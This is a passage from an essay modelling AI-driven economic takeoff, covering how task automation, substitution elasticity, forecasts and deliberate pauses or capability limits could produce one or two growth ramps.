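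Broad automation produces a ramp if it proceeds evenly. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of all tasks each year, cognitive and physical alike, and is 100 times as productive as people at each one. The table leaves out ordinary growth and assumes nobody changes jobs.

| Tasks that AI takes over that year | Output growth, elasticity 0.5 | Output growth, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 11% | 58% |
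| Fifth tenth | 20% | 58% |
| Eighth tenth | 48% | 58% |
| Ninth tenth | 91% | 58% |
| Last tenth | 990% | 58% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, growth rises every year, with no obvious start to takeoff. The first four-year doubling ends about two years before the first one-year doubling begins, so this is a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. But growth rises very steeply at the end, because the last tenth of tasks had been holding back all the others. At an elasticity of 1, the same steady automation produces a single jump in the growth rate at the beginning.

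A single ramp therefore requires that tasks depend on one another and that automation proceed at a steady pace across all of them. The steady pace looks doubtful, because AI already writes a large share of AI companies' code while robots are still learning to fold laundry. If most cognitive tasks are automated within a few years and most physical tasks much later, the ramp splits into two, with slower growth between them. Some unevenness would not cause a split, since many jobs mix the two kinds of work and businesses adopt new technology at different speeds.

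### Ability can jump when output does not

The number of steps also depends on what people measure. In the ten-year example, cognitive work changes pace once, in year 1, and then quadruples every year. Physical work changes pace once, in year 11. Total output accelerates twice, so an economist could correctly count two steps where an AI researcher or a factory owner correctly counts one.

Many forecasters expect AI to become much more capable without a matching rise in economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American growth of only 2.5% a year. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), the economists and AI experts expected growth of 3.5% by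 2050 even if AI progressed extremely fast, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

The first forecast is easy to defend, because a few years of bottlenecks could hide a large rise in ability. The second is harder, because in the survey's rapid scenario AI outperforms people at many physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, so the main bottleneck in the two-step model would be shrinking. Growth could still stay at 3.5% for another twenty years if the remaining tasks were essential and very hard to automate, or if governments prevented businesses from using the technology.

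Economic output can also be a poor guide to danger. Jones points out that bottlenecks can slow AI's benefits while speeding up its risks, because a business needs every link in a chain to work but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI with superhuman programming skill might help someone hack the financial system long before it made houses cheaper to build. For that kind of risk, the first jump in ability matters even if economic growth hardly changes.

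### Stages that people create on purpose

AI companies could also create stages by deciding when to stop and start. Suppose each trip round the software loop takes a company three months, and the company decides to wait two weeks before using each new model for research. Each trip then takes about 15% longer, so progress slows but stays smooth. A single pause in training would delay later models by at most the length of the pause, and by less if smaller-scale research continued. If robotics kept improving during the pause, the gap between the two accelerations would also shrink. Alternatively, companies could agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. These limits could turn a smooth rise into real steps, with time to prepare between them. But if research continued while a limit was in force,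 the next step could be larger and more sudden than the progress it replaced.
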